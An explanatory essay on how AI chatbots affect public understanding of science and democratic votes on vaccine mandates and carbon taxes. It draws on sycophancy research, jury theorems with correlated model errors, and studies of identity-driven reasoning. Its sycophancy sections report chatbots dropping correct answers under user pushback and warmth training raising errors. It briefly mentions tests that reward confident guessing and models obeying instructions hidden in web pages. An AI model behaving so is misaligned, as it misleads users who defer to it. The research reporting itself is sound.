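# AI, Public Understanding of Science, and Democratic Decisions on Technical Questions such as Vaccines and Climate

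## Technical questions in a democracy and the AI tools people ask about them

Democracies regularly decide technical policy questions, whose right answers depend partly on scientific facts and partly on values. Legislatures choose which vaccines a child needs before starting school, and governments choose whether to tax carbon dioxide and how heavily. Most voters and most politicians have not studied immunology or climate physics.

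People have long relied on schools, newspapers, doctors and political parties to explain the science behind political questions. Many now also ask a chatbot, a program that answers in conversation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed adults around the 2024 general election, and its paper *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote.

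Long before chatbots, people hoped that a scientifically informed public would govern itself better. *Science Literacy* (2016), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, calls this the "democratic rationale" for teaching science to everyone. The kind of question voters face determines how far the hope is justified and whether AI helps or harms.

### Facts and values in two examples

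A school vaccine requirement bars children from enrolling without certain vaccines unless they qualify for an exemption. Some of the questions it raises are factual. How well does each vaccine stop a child from catching the disease and passing it on? How often does it cause serious side effects? How much does a legal requirement raise vaccination rates beyond what free clinics and reminders achieve?

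Whether vaccinating one child protects others depends on how the disease spreads. Measles spreads between children, so vaccinating one child also protects classmates. Tetanus comes from bacteria that enter a wound, usually from soil, and does not pass between people, so the vaccine protects only the person who receives it. Protecting classmates is therefore a reason to require the measles vaccine but not the tetanus vaccine.

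Other questions are about values. How much should a parent's freedom to refuse a vaccine count against the safety of a classmate with leukaemia who cannot have it? Should parents with a religious objection get an exemption if parents with a vague unease do not? Suppose two legislators agree that ending non-medical exemptions would prevent 40 measles cases a year and push 500 families into home schooling. They could still vote differently on the bill without either making a scientific mistake.

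A carbon tax is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide that a fuel releases. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms, so a tax of $50 a tonne adds roughly 11.5 cents to the price of a litre if sellers pass it on in full. Some questions about the tax are factual, though economists answer them with wide margins of error: how much less people would drive, how fast power companies would give up coal, and which households would lose the largest share of their income. Who ought to pay and what people alive now owe to people in 2100 are questions of values. A voter can therefore accept every major finding of climate science and oppose the tax as unfair to rural drivers, or doubt the science and support the tax for its revenue.

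Factual questions and value judgements are sometimes hard to separate. Whether a vaccine is safe depends on both its rate of side effects and a judgement about what rate is acceptable. Estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide depend on how much weight the economist gives to future harm, which is partly an ethical choice. Still, the distinction is useful for judging both voters and chatbots, because researchers can mark answers as right or wrong only on the factual part.

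### How public understanding reaches policy

Public beliefs about a technical question affect policy most directly in a referendum, where voters themselves decide on a measure such as a carbon tax. Elections reflect those beliefs less precisely, because candidates take positions on many issues and a voter who cares about vaccine rules may care more about wages.

Politicians also anticipate public opinion. A minister who expects anger over fuel prices may drop a carbon tax before anyone votes on it. That decision depends on the minister's guess about what the public thinks, which may be wrong.

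The remaining route is compliance with a policy after a government adopts it. Parents who distrust a required vaccine can seek an exemption or homeschool their children, and if enough do, the requirement achieves little. A carbon tax is harder to refuse because governments can collect it from fuel companies, but households still choose whether to respond to higher fuel prices by changing their car or heating.

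### Literacy, consensus, deference and misinformation

Scientific literacy is knowledge of basic scientific facts and methods, and researchers usually measure it with a short quiz. The term dates from 1958 and has never had a settled meaning; the National Academies cite one effort that found 270 meanings and rationales for scientific and technological literacy. Surveys measure something much narrower. Since 1988, a regular US government survey has asked the public true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about established science, as well as questions about probability and, later, how to test a drug.

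Defenders of such quizzes treat the answers as a sample of a person's wider knowledge, much as a poll samples a population. That is reasonable for comparing groups, but a high score does not show that someone knows how measles spreads, let alone what an exemption law does.

Nobody can check everything, so people rely on deference, which means accepting a claim because a trusted source makes it, without being able to check it. Scientists do this too, as when an immunologist takes most climate science on trust. Deference serves people well when their source reports the scientific consensus, a conclusion that nearly all qualified researchers in a field accept.

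The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) describes how scientific consensus forms slowly through repeated experiments, peer review and bodies that write guidelines. Consensus can also change. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the accepted view was that the virus spread through surfaces, but evidence then shifted it towards spread through the air. The committee also concedes that consensus partly reflects power, because journals, funders and official bodies have more say than dissenters. It does not conclude that every finding is likely to change. Scientists have tested the genetic basis of heredity, for example, so thoroughly that a substantial change is very unlikely.

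Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whether or not the person spreading them knows it. For science, the National Academies committee defines it as claims inconsistent with the weight of accepted evidence "at the time", so a sentence can become misinformation as evidence accumulates. This matters for a chatbot that has learned from old text. The committee left intent out of its definition because intent is hard to establish and belongs to the speaker, not to the claim. David Lazer, a committee member, says in Northeastern University's *Systemic solutions urged to counter spread of science misinformation* that misinformation harms democracy and public policy, but in its own text the committee treats the extent of the harm as an open question.

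### How a chatbot produces an answer

These chatbots run on large language models, which developers first train on vast amounts of text to produce text, then train further to follow instructions. In the first stage, the model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a passage. The training process then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. When the finished model answers a question, it also writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the ones before. An early mistake can therefore lead to more mistakes. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes this as a "snowball effect."

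False statements in the training text are an obvious source of error, but clean text would not remove the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a link between writing and judging. A model that writes only valid statements could also serve as a test of whether a statement is valid. Where no such test can succeed, the model must make errors when it writes. Their bound is roughly

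error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × error rate in telling valid statements from invalid ones.

Birthdays are their example, since no pattern connects a person to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been through this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. By the same logic, a chatbot without further help should be more reliable on whether the measles vaccine works, which thousands of documents discuss, than on one county's vaccine exemption rate in 2019.

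OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the further training that comes next for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, written by people or by existing models. Then the model writes answers to many prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

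This stage can make models more truthful, though the scores are only a stand-in for truth. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model that guesses when unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know", so developers who try to raise test scores end up rewarding confident guesses.

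A company can also steer a finished model without retraining it by using a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually does not see. Such a prompt could instruct a chatbot to argue against carbon taxes. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Other companies that build on its models write their own instructions.

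Many chatbots also search the web. The program sends a query and places text from the pages it finds alongside the user's question, and the model writes an answer from both. Search supplies recent and obscure facts, along with any errors the pages contain. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also lists the danger that a model may follow malicious instructions hidden in a website.

Errors from any of these stages look the same to the reader. Schäfer, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that a wrong answer can sound convincingly factual, and that spotting it often takes expertise in the subject. So people who ask a chatbot about vaccines are mostly deferring to it.

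### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. A chatbot is sycophantic if it drops a correct statement about side effects because a parent objects, but not if it respects the parent's view that families should make medical decisions, because that view expresses a value. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) separates value-based claims from claims that evidence can refute in its measure of sycophancy, and counts agreement as a failure only where the claim called for correction.

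*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that AI assistants can defer to users even when the users are wrong. The researchers asked five assistants factual questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often gave up correct answers. In a separate test, accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. Those models are long out of date, but the researchers' explanation is still influential. They proposed that people rating answers tend to prefer ones that match their views, and that training on the ratings passes this preference on to the models.

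In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes. The updated model was so agreeable that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI thinks the new signal probably contributed to the agreeableness.

Newer evidence suggests that human ratings explain less of AI models' tendency to agree with users than previously thought. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, re-examined three large sets of ratings and found that raters favoured agreeable answers only slightly, and often most strongly when the user was right. Personal information had a clearer effect. When the researchers placed a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The users were synthetic and each test was a single message, so this figure is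 a weak guide to the effect's size in daily use.

An AI tool's tone can also affect its accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound friendlier. When users stated a false belief, the warm versions' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Three of the models were also trained on the same conversations in a cold style and showed no comparable loss of accuracy, which suggests that the warmth caused the additional errors, rather than retraining itself.

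Web search may make models less likely to agree with users. When a seemingly reliable source in the prompt contradicts the user, models' answers more often follow the source, according to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). This helps only if the source is in fact reliable.

### How to read a trial

Much of the evidence on how chatbots affect people comes from randomised trials. Researchers assign participants to groups by chance, so any differences between the groups at the start are due to luck. Comparing chatbot users with non-users gives much weaker evidence, because the users may have been younger or better informed from the start.

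What a trial can show depends on its comparison group. A no-treatment group gets nothing relevant, so beating it shows only that the chatbot is better than nothing. An active control group gets the best existing alternative, such as an official leaflet or a search engine. In AISI trials with 2,858 people in the UK, participants rated true and false claims on four issues, including vaccines and climate change, then researched two randomly chosen issues with a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Their knowledge improved most on the issues they had researched, and by about the same amount with either tool. This result supports both the claim that chatbots inform voters and the claim that they add nothing to web search.

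Trials often report effects as points on a scale from 0 to 100. If average agreement that a vaccine is safe rises from 60 to 65 in the chatbot group and from 60 to 62 in the control group, the effect is 3 points. One step on a 7-point scale, which has six intervals, corresponds to about 17 points out of 100.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much answers vary between people. If the SD is 25 points, a 5-point effect is 0.2 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, this would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

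Percentages need similar care, because an increase can sound much worse in relative terms than in percentage points, even when both figures are correct. In tests on plain questions, Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average. They also report this as an average relative increase of 60%, which is high because the original models made few errors on some of the tests.

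Timing matters as well. A belief that shifts minutes after a conversation may drift back, and only a follow-up weeks or months later can tell. Then there is the question of what the researchers measured:

| Outcome | School vaccine requirement | Carbon tax |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The vaccine prevents measles | The tax would cut emissions |
| Intention | I plan to vaccinate my child | I plan to drive less |
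| Behaviour | A clinic record shows the dose | Fuel purchases fall |
| Support for a policy | Schools should require the vaccine | The government should adopt the tax |

A parent may vaccinate all their children and still oppose a vaccination requirement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real personal conflict with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one were about 10% less willing to make amends afterwards. The study recorded only what people said they would do, so it is unknown whether anyone later apologised.

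## What theory says about informed voters and shared sources of information

Trials measure how a chatbot changes individual beliefs. An election combines the beliefs of millions of voters, and the result can be far more accurate than the average voter or, if many voters rely on the same newspaper, no more accurate than that newspaper. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave the first mathematical account of how combining votes affects accuracy.

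### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are independent, meaning that one voter being right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under those assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the electorate grows.

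Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, works through a case with three voters who are each right two-thirds of the time. All three are right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27. There are three ways for exactly two to be right, each with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27, which adds 12/27. The majority is therefore right 20/27 of the time, or about 74%, against 67% for one voter. For any odd number of voters n, the probability is

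the sum of C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h), for every h from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of n.

If each voter is right only 51% of the time, the number of correct votes among 1,001 voters averages about 10 more than half, and luck typically moves the total by about 16 either way. The majority is right about 74% of the time. Among 10,001 voters, the average is about 100 more than half and luck typically moves the total by 50, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

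This calculation multiplies the voters' probabilities together, which is valid only if the voters are independent. A secret ballot stops people from copying one another's votes, but it does not make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who have seen the same evidence tend to be right or wrong together. When the accepted view was that COVID-19 spread through surfaces, polling a hundred times as many people would not have corrected it.

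Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of Condorcet's jury theorem that allows for voters sharing evidence. In this version, voters are right more often than not across questions in general, but misleading evidence can make most of them wrong on a particular question. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but even an enormous electorate is right only about as often as its shared evidence points to the right answer. Education and public debate therefore matter much more than in Condorcet's version, where a large electorate of slightly competent voters is already close to infallible.

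### When many voters follow one source

*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews decades of work on voters who influence one another. One result, from 1989, is that a single very influential source can cap a group's accuracy no matter how large the group is.

A simple model shows how few followers that takes. Let a share s of a large electorate vote as one source recommends, while everyone else votes independently and is right with probability p. When the source is wrong, all its followers are wrong, so the share of correct votes is (1 − s)p. The majority is still right only if that exceeds one half, which means

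s < 1 − 1/(2p).

The limit is 3.8% of the electorate for p = 0.52 and 16.7% for p = 0.60. Above the limit, the majority is right if and only if the source is right.

A shared source can also correct a vote that would otherwise go wrong. If each voter deciding alone has a 45% chance of being right (p = 0.45), a large electorate without the source will almost certainly choose badly. When the source is right and a share s of voters follow it, the correct share of the vote is s + (1 − s)p, which exceeds one half once s exceeds 9.1%. The table assumes the source is right 90% of the time.

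| Accuracy of independent voters | Share following the source | Majority right without the source | Majority right with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 3% | Almost always | Almost always |
| 52% | 10% | Almost always | 90% |
| 60% | 10% | Almost always | Almost always |
| 60% | 20% | Almost always | 90% |
| 45% | 5% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 45% | 10% | Almost never | 90% |

In the second row, the source raises voters' average accuracy from 52% to about 56% but makes the electorate as a whole less accurate. Voters who follow the source are all wrong on the same questions, so their mistakes no longer cancel out.

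AISI's figure of 13% of eligible UK voters using a chatbot for election information in 2024 lies between the limits for p = 0.52 and p = 0.60. The figure is two years old, and people who use a chatbot don't necessarily vote in line with its answers.

Independent voters are also an unrealistic baseline, because parties and newspapers have long had large followings. Suppose a fifth of voters follow a newspaper that is right 80% of the time, and the rest are independently right 52% of the time. If the newspaper's followers switch to a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the chance that the majority is right rises from 80% to 90%. A chatbot's effect on a vote therefore depends on which sources it replaces. It also depends on who runs the chatbot, because a company that changes its chatbot's instructions could sway all its followers at once.

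The limits apply only to people who follow the source when it is wrong. If half of a chatbot's users noticed its mistakes and then judged for themselves, twice as many people could use it before it decided the vote. Estlund argued that deference can even raise voters' accuracy without breaking their independence. In his example, a leader is right 80% of the time and two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time. Each voter is then right 60% of the time, up from 55%, and whether one is right is still independent of whether the other is. But the example works only because, when the leader is right, the two voters are right together less often than they would be by chance, and it is hard to see why chatbot users would follow that pattern. A perfectly sycophantic chatbot would also preserve independence, but only because it would give each user their own opinion back.

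The model assumes that the whole vote is about a question with a right answer, but technical policy questions also depend on values. Suppose values alone settle 60% of the votes on a carbon tax and those votes split evenly, while the other 40% depend on whether the tax would cut emissions. The same limits then apply within the 40%. With p = 0.52, a wrong source can change the result if its followers make up only about 1.5% of the whole electorate. If the votes based on values favor one side heavily enough, voters' beliefs about emissions can't change the outcome.

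### Several chatbots with similar mistakes

People use different chatbots, which would make the majority wrong much less often if the chatbots' mistakes were unrelated. Suppose 12% of voters follow chatbots and each of the rest is independently right 52% of the time. If all the followers use one chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. If they divide equally among three chatbots that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, the majority is wrong only when at least two chatbots are wrong on the same question, which happens 2.8% of the time.

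Evidence suggests that language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

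Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts n correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. "Wrong" in this test meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, often on sentences that people read differently, so the figure may not carry over to facts about vaccines.

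Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. The paper also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people on Metaculus, a forecasting website, after ChatGPT's launch, and detected no influence. This is weak evidence that the models' errors don't spread to voters, because Metaculus forecasters are more accurate than the models were and the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

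A person who consults several chatbots also has to interpret their disagreements. Three independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time will disagree on 27% of yes-or-no questions. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with 20 such advisers the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but at least two advisers take each side about 61% of the time. Someone who takes every split as a sign that nobody knows would reject a very reliable answer. When advisers' errors are correlated, people may instead trust their agreement too much. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, while unanimous answers from independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

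### Why voters stay uninformed, and whether their errors cancel

How much a shared source helps or harms depends on how often voters would be right without it. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that most voters have little reason to learn which choice is right, and he called their ignorance rational. Suppose the right decision on a carbon tax is worth $1,000 to a voter, and one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding a referendum. Voting the right way is then worth a tenth of a cent to that voter, too little to justify an evening studying the economics of carbon pricing. A chatbot cuts the evening to a few minutes, but it saves less time on checking the answer, and by Downs's reasoning even ten minutes of checking is too much.

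The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued in *The Rational Public* (1992) that the public as a whole can still respond sensibly, because individual errors are largely random and cancel out. If 90% of voters toss a coin and the other 10% know the answer, the correct answer gets 45% + 10% = 55% of the vote.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that many errors are systematic. For example, he argued that the public underestimates the benefits of markets and foreign trade. If the informed 10% of voters all choose correctly but only 40% of the other 90% do, the right side gets 10% + 36% = 46% of the vote and loses. Extending Downs's reasoning, Caplan also argued that people can keep beliefs they enjoy because their own mistaken vote does them almost no harm. Surveys can test whether errors about vaccines and climate are systematic.

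A popular and mostly accurate chatbot would help most if Caplan is right that voters' errors lean in one direction, since it could correct them. If Page and Shapiro are right that individual errors largely cancel out, it mainly adds a risk that many voters will make the same mistake. The chatbot could also have learned the public's mistakes from its training text. Spiro found that human forecasters before ChatGPT erred on much the same kinds of topic as the models did, though the comparison covered only five topic categories.

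Arthur Lupia, a political scientist, doubted that voters need detailed knowledge. A voter who knows that oil companies oppose a carbon tax, and knows what oil companies want, can often use their opposition as a cue to tell which side suits her without reading the bill. In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins explain when such cues work. The voter must believe that the source knows more than she does, and that it either shares her interests or has some outside reason to be truthful, such as a penalty for lying. If either belief is wrong, the cue can mislead her.

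A chatbot's own verdict on the tax is a poor cue by this standard. Many users will reasonably believe that the chatbot has more information than they do, but they cannot tell what its interests are the way they can with an oil company. The chatbot may be more useful for finding cues from other people, such as who endorses the tax and who pays for the campaign against it.

### Giving more power to people who know more

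Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), treats voter ignorance as a reason to consider epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. He argues that citizens have a right not to live under high-stakes decisions that others make incompetently. One arrangement he discusses would give extra votes to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge.

The jury theorem can favor either experts or voters, depending on how accurate the voters are. Eleven independent experts who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 92% of the time. A group of 10,001 independent voters who are each right 51% of the time does better, at about 98%. If each voter is right only 49% of the time, their majority is right about 2% of the time.

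In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Hélène Landemore argues that democracies can reach accurate decisions because a large, inclusive group has more ways of looking at a problem, which can matter more than its members' individual ability. Economists trained on the same models tend to miss the same things, as do similar chatbots. Landemore draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a random mix of problem-solvers outperforms a team of the best individuals. The theorem assumes that the problem-solvers recognise a better solution when they see it, and critics, including Brennan, doubt that electorates do.

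Estlund's objection is about authority. He grants that some citizens know more than others, but in his later work he argues that nobody can establish who they are beyond reasonable doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concludes that people who lose their say could rightfully object to living under the others' rule. He also worries that the people a test favours may share some bias that the test does not detect.

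Giving extra votes on a school vaccine bill to people who score well on a scientific literacy quiz would reward the wrong knowledge. Even a perfect test of the relevant facts would not show whose view of parental freedom should prevail.

### How a novice chooses between experts

If voters keep equal power but cannot master the science, they have to decide whom to defer to. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice who cannot judge a question can justifiably trust one of two experts who disagree about it. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other ratings, signs of interest or bias, and past record.

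Experts' arguments are hard for a novice to use, because a novice usually cannot tell whether the premises are true. A novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not, and Goldman accepts this as indirect evidence. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, which may show only practice at debating. Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

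Counting the experts who support a claim can mislead when some of them are repeating others. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Her endorsement is four times as likely if the claim is true, so it moves a novice from even odds to 80% confidence. A second expert of the same quality who reached the view independently multiplies the odds by four again, which raises confidence to 94%. A disciple who repeats whatever the first expert believes adds no evidence, so confidence stays at 80%. The same holds for someone who copies her only sometimes, provided he is as likely to copy her when she is wrong as when she is right. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes Goldman's proof and denies that such opinions are worthless in general. Even so, someone who asks three chatbots and counts their answers as three independent opinions may overestimate the evidence.

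Goldman thinks that an expert's past record may be the best evidence a novice has for whether to trust them. A novice cannot calculate the date of an eclipse but can see whether it happens on the predicted day, and an astronomer who is repeatedly right earns trust. Many of a chatbot's answers can be checked in the same way, such as a train time or instructions for a repair. But success on these questions is weak evidence that the chatbot is right about vaccine side effects, because its reliability depends partly on how well documented a fact is.

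Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more confident in lay people. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and a web connection can judge whose scientific testimony to trust. They can rank people by expertise, from lay people through scientists in other fields to leading researchers in the relevant field. They can look for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or a record of misleading quotation, and see whether someone answers critics or just repeats a refuted claim. They can also look for a consensus in literature reviews, surveys of experts and the statements of scientific academies.

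Anderson looked for the scientific consensus on climate change using only the first few results of a simple Google search and the prominent links from them. Wikipedia led her to the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which put the chance that humans had caused most of the recent warming at 90% or more. It also led her to a review of the scientific literature in which 75% of papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. She concluded that Americans who doubted the consensus were able to find it but not inclined to, and she blamed the media, politically divided social networks and people's habit of distrusting experts whose findings offend their values.

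Climate change is a favourable test because scientists had already surveyed and documented their agreement. Anderson, a professional philosopher, also knew what to look for. A parent looking up a vaccine that regulators approved last month may find no review or survey of scientists, and only a few sentences about its safety on Wikipedia.

### A chatbot as guide, or as one more expert

A chatbot with web search could do much of the searching that Anderson's method requires. It can find out whether the author of an article on vaccine injuries has published research in immunology, who funds her institute, and whether medical academies have issued statements on the subject. A lay person can check these facts by opening a link, but can't check a claim about immune responses that way. A chatbot might also help where Anderson's method is weakest, by explaining what a funding disclosure means or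 why one survey of experts is better than another.

When people ask a chatbot directly whether a vaccine is safe, they have to judge it as they would an expert, but several of the usual tests don't work. It has no degree or publication record, and the interests that matter are those of the company behind it. Anderson's test of responsiveness can even mislead people, because a sycophantic chatbot will look open-minded when it gives in to their objections.

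A voter could ask an AI for evidence of a scientific consensus, with links, and open two of them in a few minutes. According to Downs's theory, few voters will bother, because one vote is very unlikely to change the result. A parent deciding about her own child's vaccination has far more reason to check, because her decision determines what happens and her child bears the consequences.

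## Surveys of scientific knowledge, political identity and trust in experts

People who read about vaccines or carbon taxes may end up disagreeing with scientists. For decades, the standard explanation was that they know too little. According to this "deficit" view, people distrust nuclear power or genetic science because they don't understand it, and teaching them the facts would bring their opinions closer to scientists'. If this view is right, the systematic errors that worried Caplan are mostly gaps in knowledge that a good textbook or an accurate chatbot could fill.

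### The small average effect of knowledge

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) tested the deficit view on 193 national surveys from 40 countries. Every survey included a short quiz on scientific facts and questions about attitudes to science or to a particular technology. The researchers estimated how attitudes varied with quiz scores after adjusting for sex, age and education, then averaged the 499 results. A person one standard deviation above the mean on the quiz was about 0.08 standard deviations more favourable to science, which would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 53rd percentile.

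The link was stronger, at 0.14, for general questions such as whether science does more harm than good. General knowledge made almost no difference to opinions of genetically modified (GM) food, but knowledge of biology and genetics had an effect of about 0.07. Knowing the science behind the particular question therefore seems to matter.

For environmental science, the link with general knowledge was slightly negative. This is weaker evidence against the deficit view than it seems, because one of the questions asked whether science will solve environmental problems without much change in how people live. A well-informed person has good reason to doubt that, even if they agree with scientists about the climate.

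On average, people who know more about science view it slightly more favorably. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, found this positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries. Surveys like these can't show whether learning science improves people's attitudes toward it or people learn more because they already like it.

### Climate change divides the well informed

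Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, asked 1,540 US adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. They also tested the participants' scientific literacy and numeracy, the ability to understand and use quantitative information. People with higher scores worried very slightly less about climate change, whereas the deficit view predicts that they would worry more. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for literacy and −0.09 for numeracy, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 means a perfect one.

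Values made a much larger difference. People who favoured social hierarchy and disliked government interference rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while people who favoured equality and collective action rated it at 7.4. Concern rose slightly with literacy and numeracy among the egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell slightly among the hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the best-informed members of the two groups were further apart than the least informed. The researchers found the same pattern for nuclear power.

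Many accounts of the study overstate the effect of literacy. Correlations of this size account for roughly 1% of the variation in concern within each group, and the gap of more than four points between the groups is mostly unrelated to how much science people know. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that science lessons alone would produce agreement.

Kahan explains this by identity-protective reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it fits the beliefs of their own group. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends over it. Kahan and colleagues imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who tells his coworkers that he is anxious about global warming, and an English professor in Boston who tells hers that the consensus is a hoax. Each might be better off personally believing what everyone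 around them believes. Caplan makes a similar argument about enjoyable beliefs.

On this account, knowledge and skill can make matters worse, because a person who is good with numbers is also good at finding flaws in an unwelcome study and finding studies that support their group's view. The researchers offered this interpretation provisionally and called for experiments to test it.

### What people know and who they are

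A survey question about a scientific fact can measure something other than knowledge. In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, Kahan examined a true-or-false question, long used in the US government's science survey, about whether humans developed from earlier species of animals. Among people with average scores on a wider test of science comprehension, relatively non-religious people had about an 80% chance of answering "true", and relatively religious people had about a 30% chance. When the statement began with "According to the theory of evolution", the difference disappeared. Many religious respondents knew what the theory claims but did not want to endorse it.

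Kahan then built a similar test for climate science. Most of its items asked what climate scientists believe, and he chose them so that neither worried nor sceptical people could score well by following their feelings. A worried person would tend to agree, correctly, that warming will flood coastal regions, but also, wrongly, that it will cause more skin cancer.

People who accepted human-caused warming scored no better on this test than people who rejected it. Party predicted acceptance much better. At an average level of general science comprehension, a liberal Democrat had close to an 80% chance of accepting that humans are the main cause of warming, and a conservative Republican had less than a 20% chance. At one standard deviation above average, the figures were 90% and 13%.

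People still have gaps in their knowledge of the science. A person with an average score on the climate test had only about a 20% chance of knowing that extra carbon dioxide does not reduce photosynthesis. The results also don't prove that identity is at work whenever someone rejects what scientists believe. A Republican who can report the scientists' view and still disagrees may be protecting his standing among friends, or he may think that climate scientists are untrustworthy. Against the second explanation, Kahan points to surveys in which people on both sides say that the scientific consensus supports them, which suggests that few people knowingly reject it.

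### The skin-cream experiment and its replications

In the best-known experiment on identity-protective reasoning, reported in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) showed 1,111 US adults a small table of results from an invented study. Some saw a test of a cream for skin rashes, while others saw a comparison of crime in cities that had and had not banned carrying concealed handguns. Everyone saw the same numbers, but the researchers swapped the column headings at random, so that the cream either helped or harmed, and the ban was associated with either less crime or more.

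*Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of such a table, here with the percentages added:

| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The right way to read the table is to compare shares, and crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control than of the cities without it. At a glance, gun control looks harmful because 223 is the largest number in the table. Most people find the comparison hard, and 59% of participants in the 2017 experiment chose the wrong answer.

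When the data were about a skin cream, more numerate people did better whatever their politics. When the data were about a gun ban, numeracy helped much more if the right answer suited a person's party. Kahan and colleagues estimated that highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer favoured their own side rather than the other. Among less numerate partisans, the gap was 25 points. The researchers suggest that numerate people accept the quick answer when they like it and do the arithmetic when they don't. The 20-point difference between the gaps has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be small.

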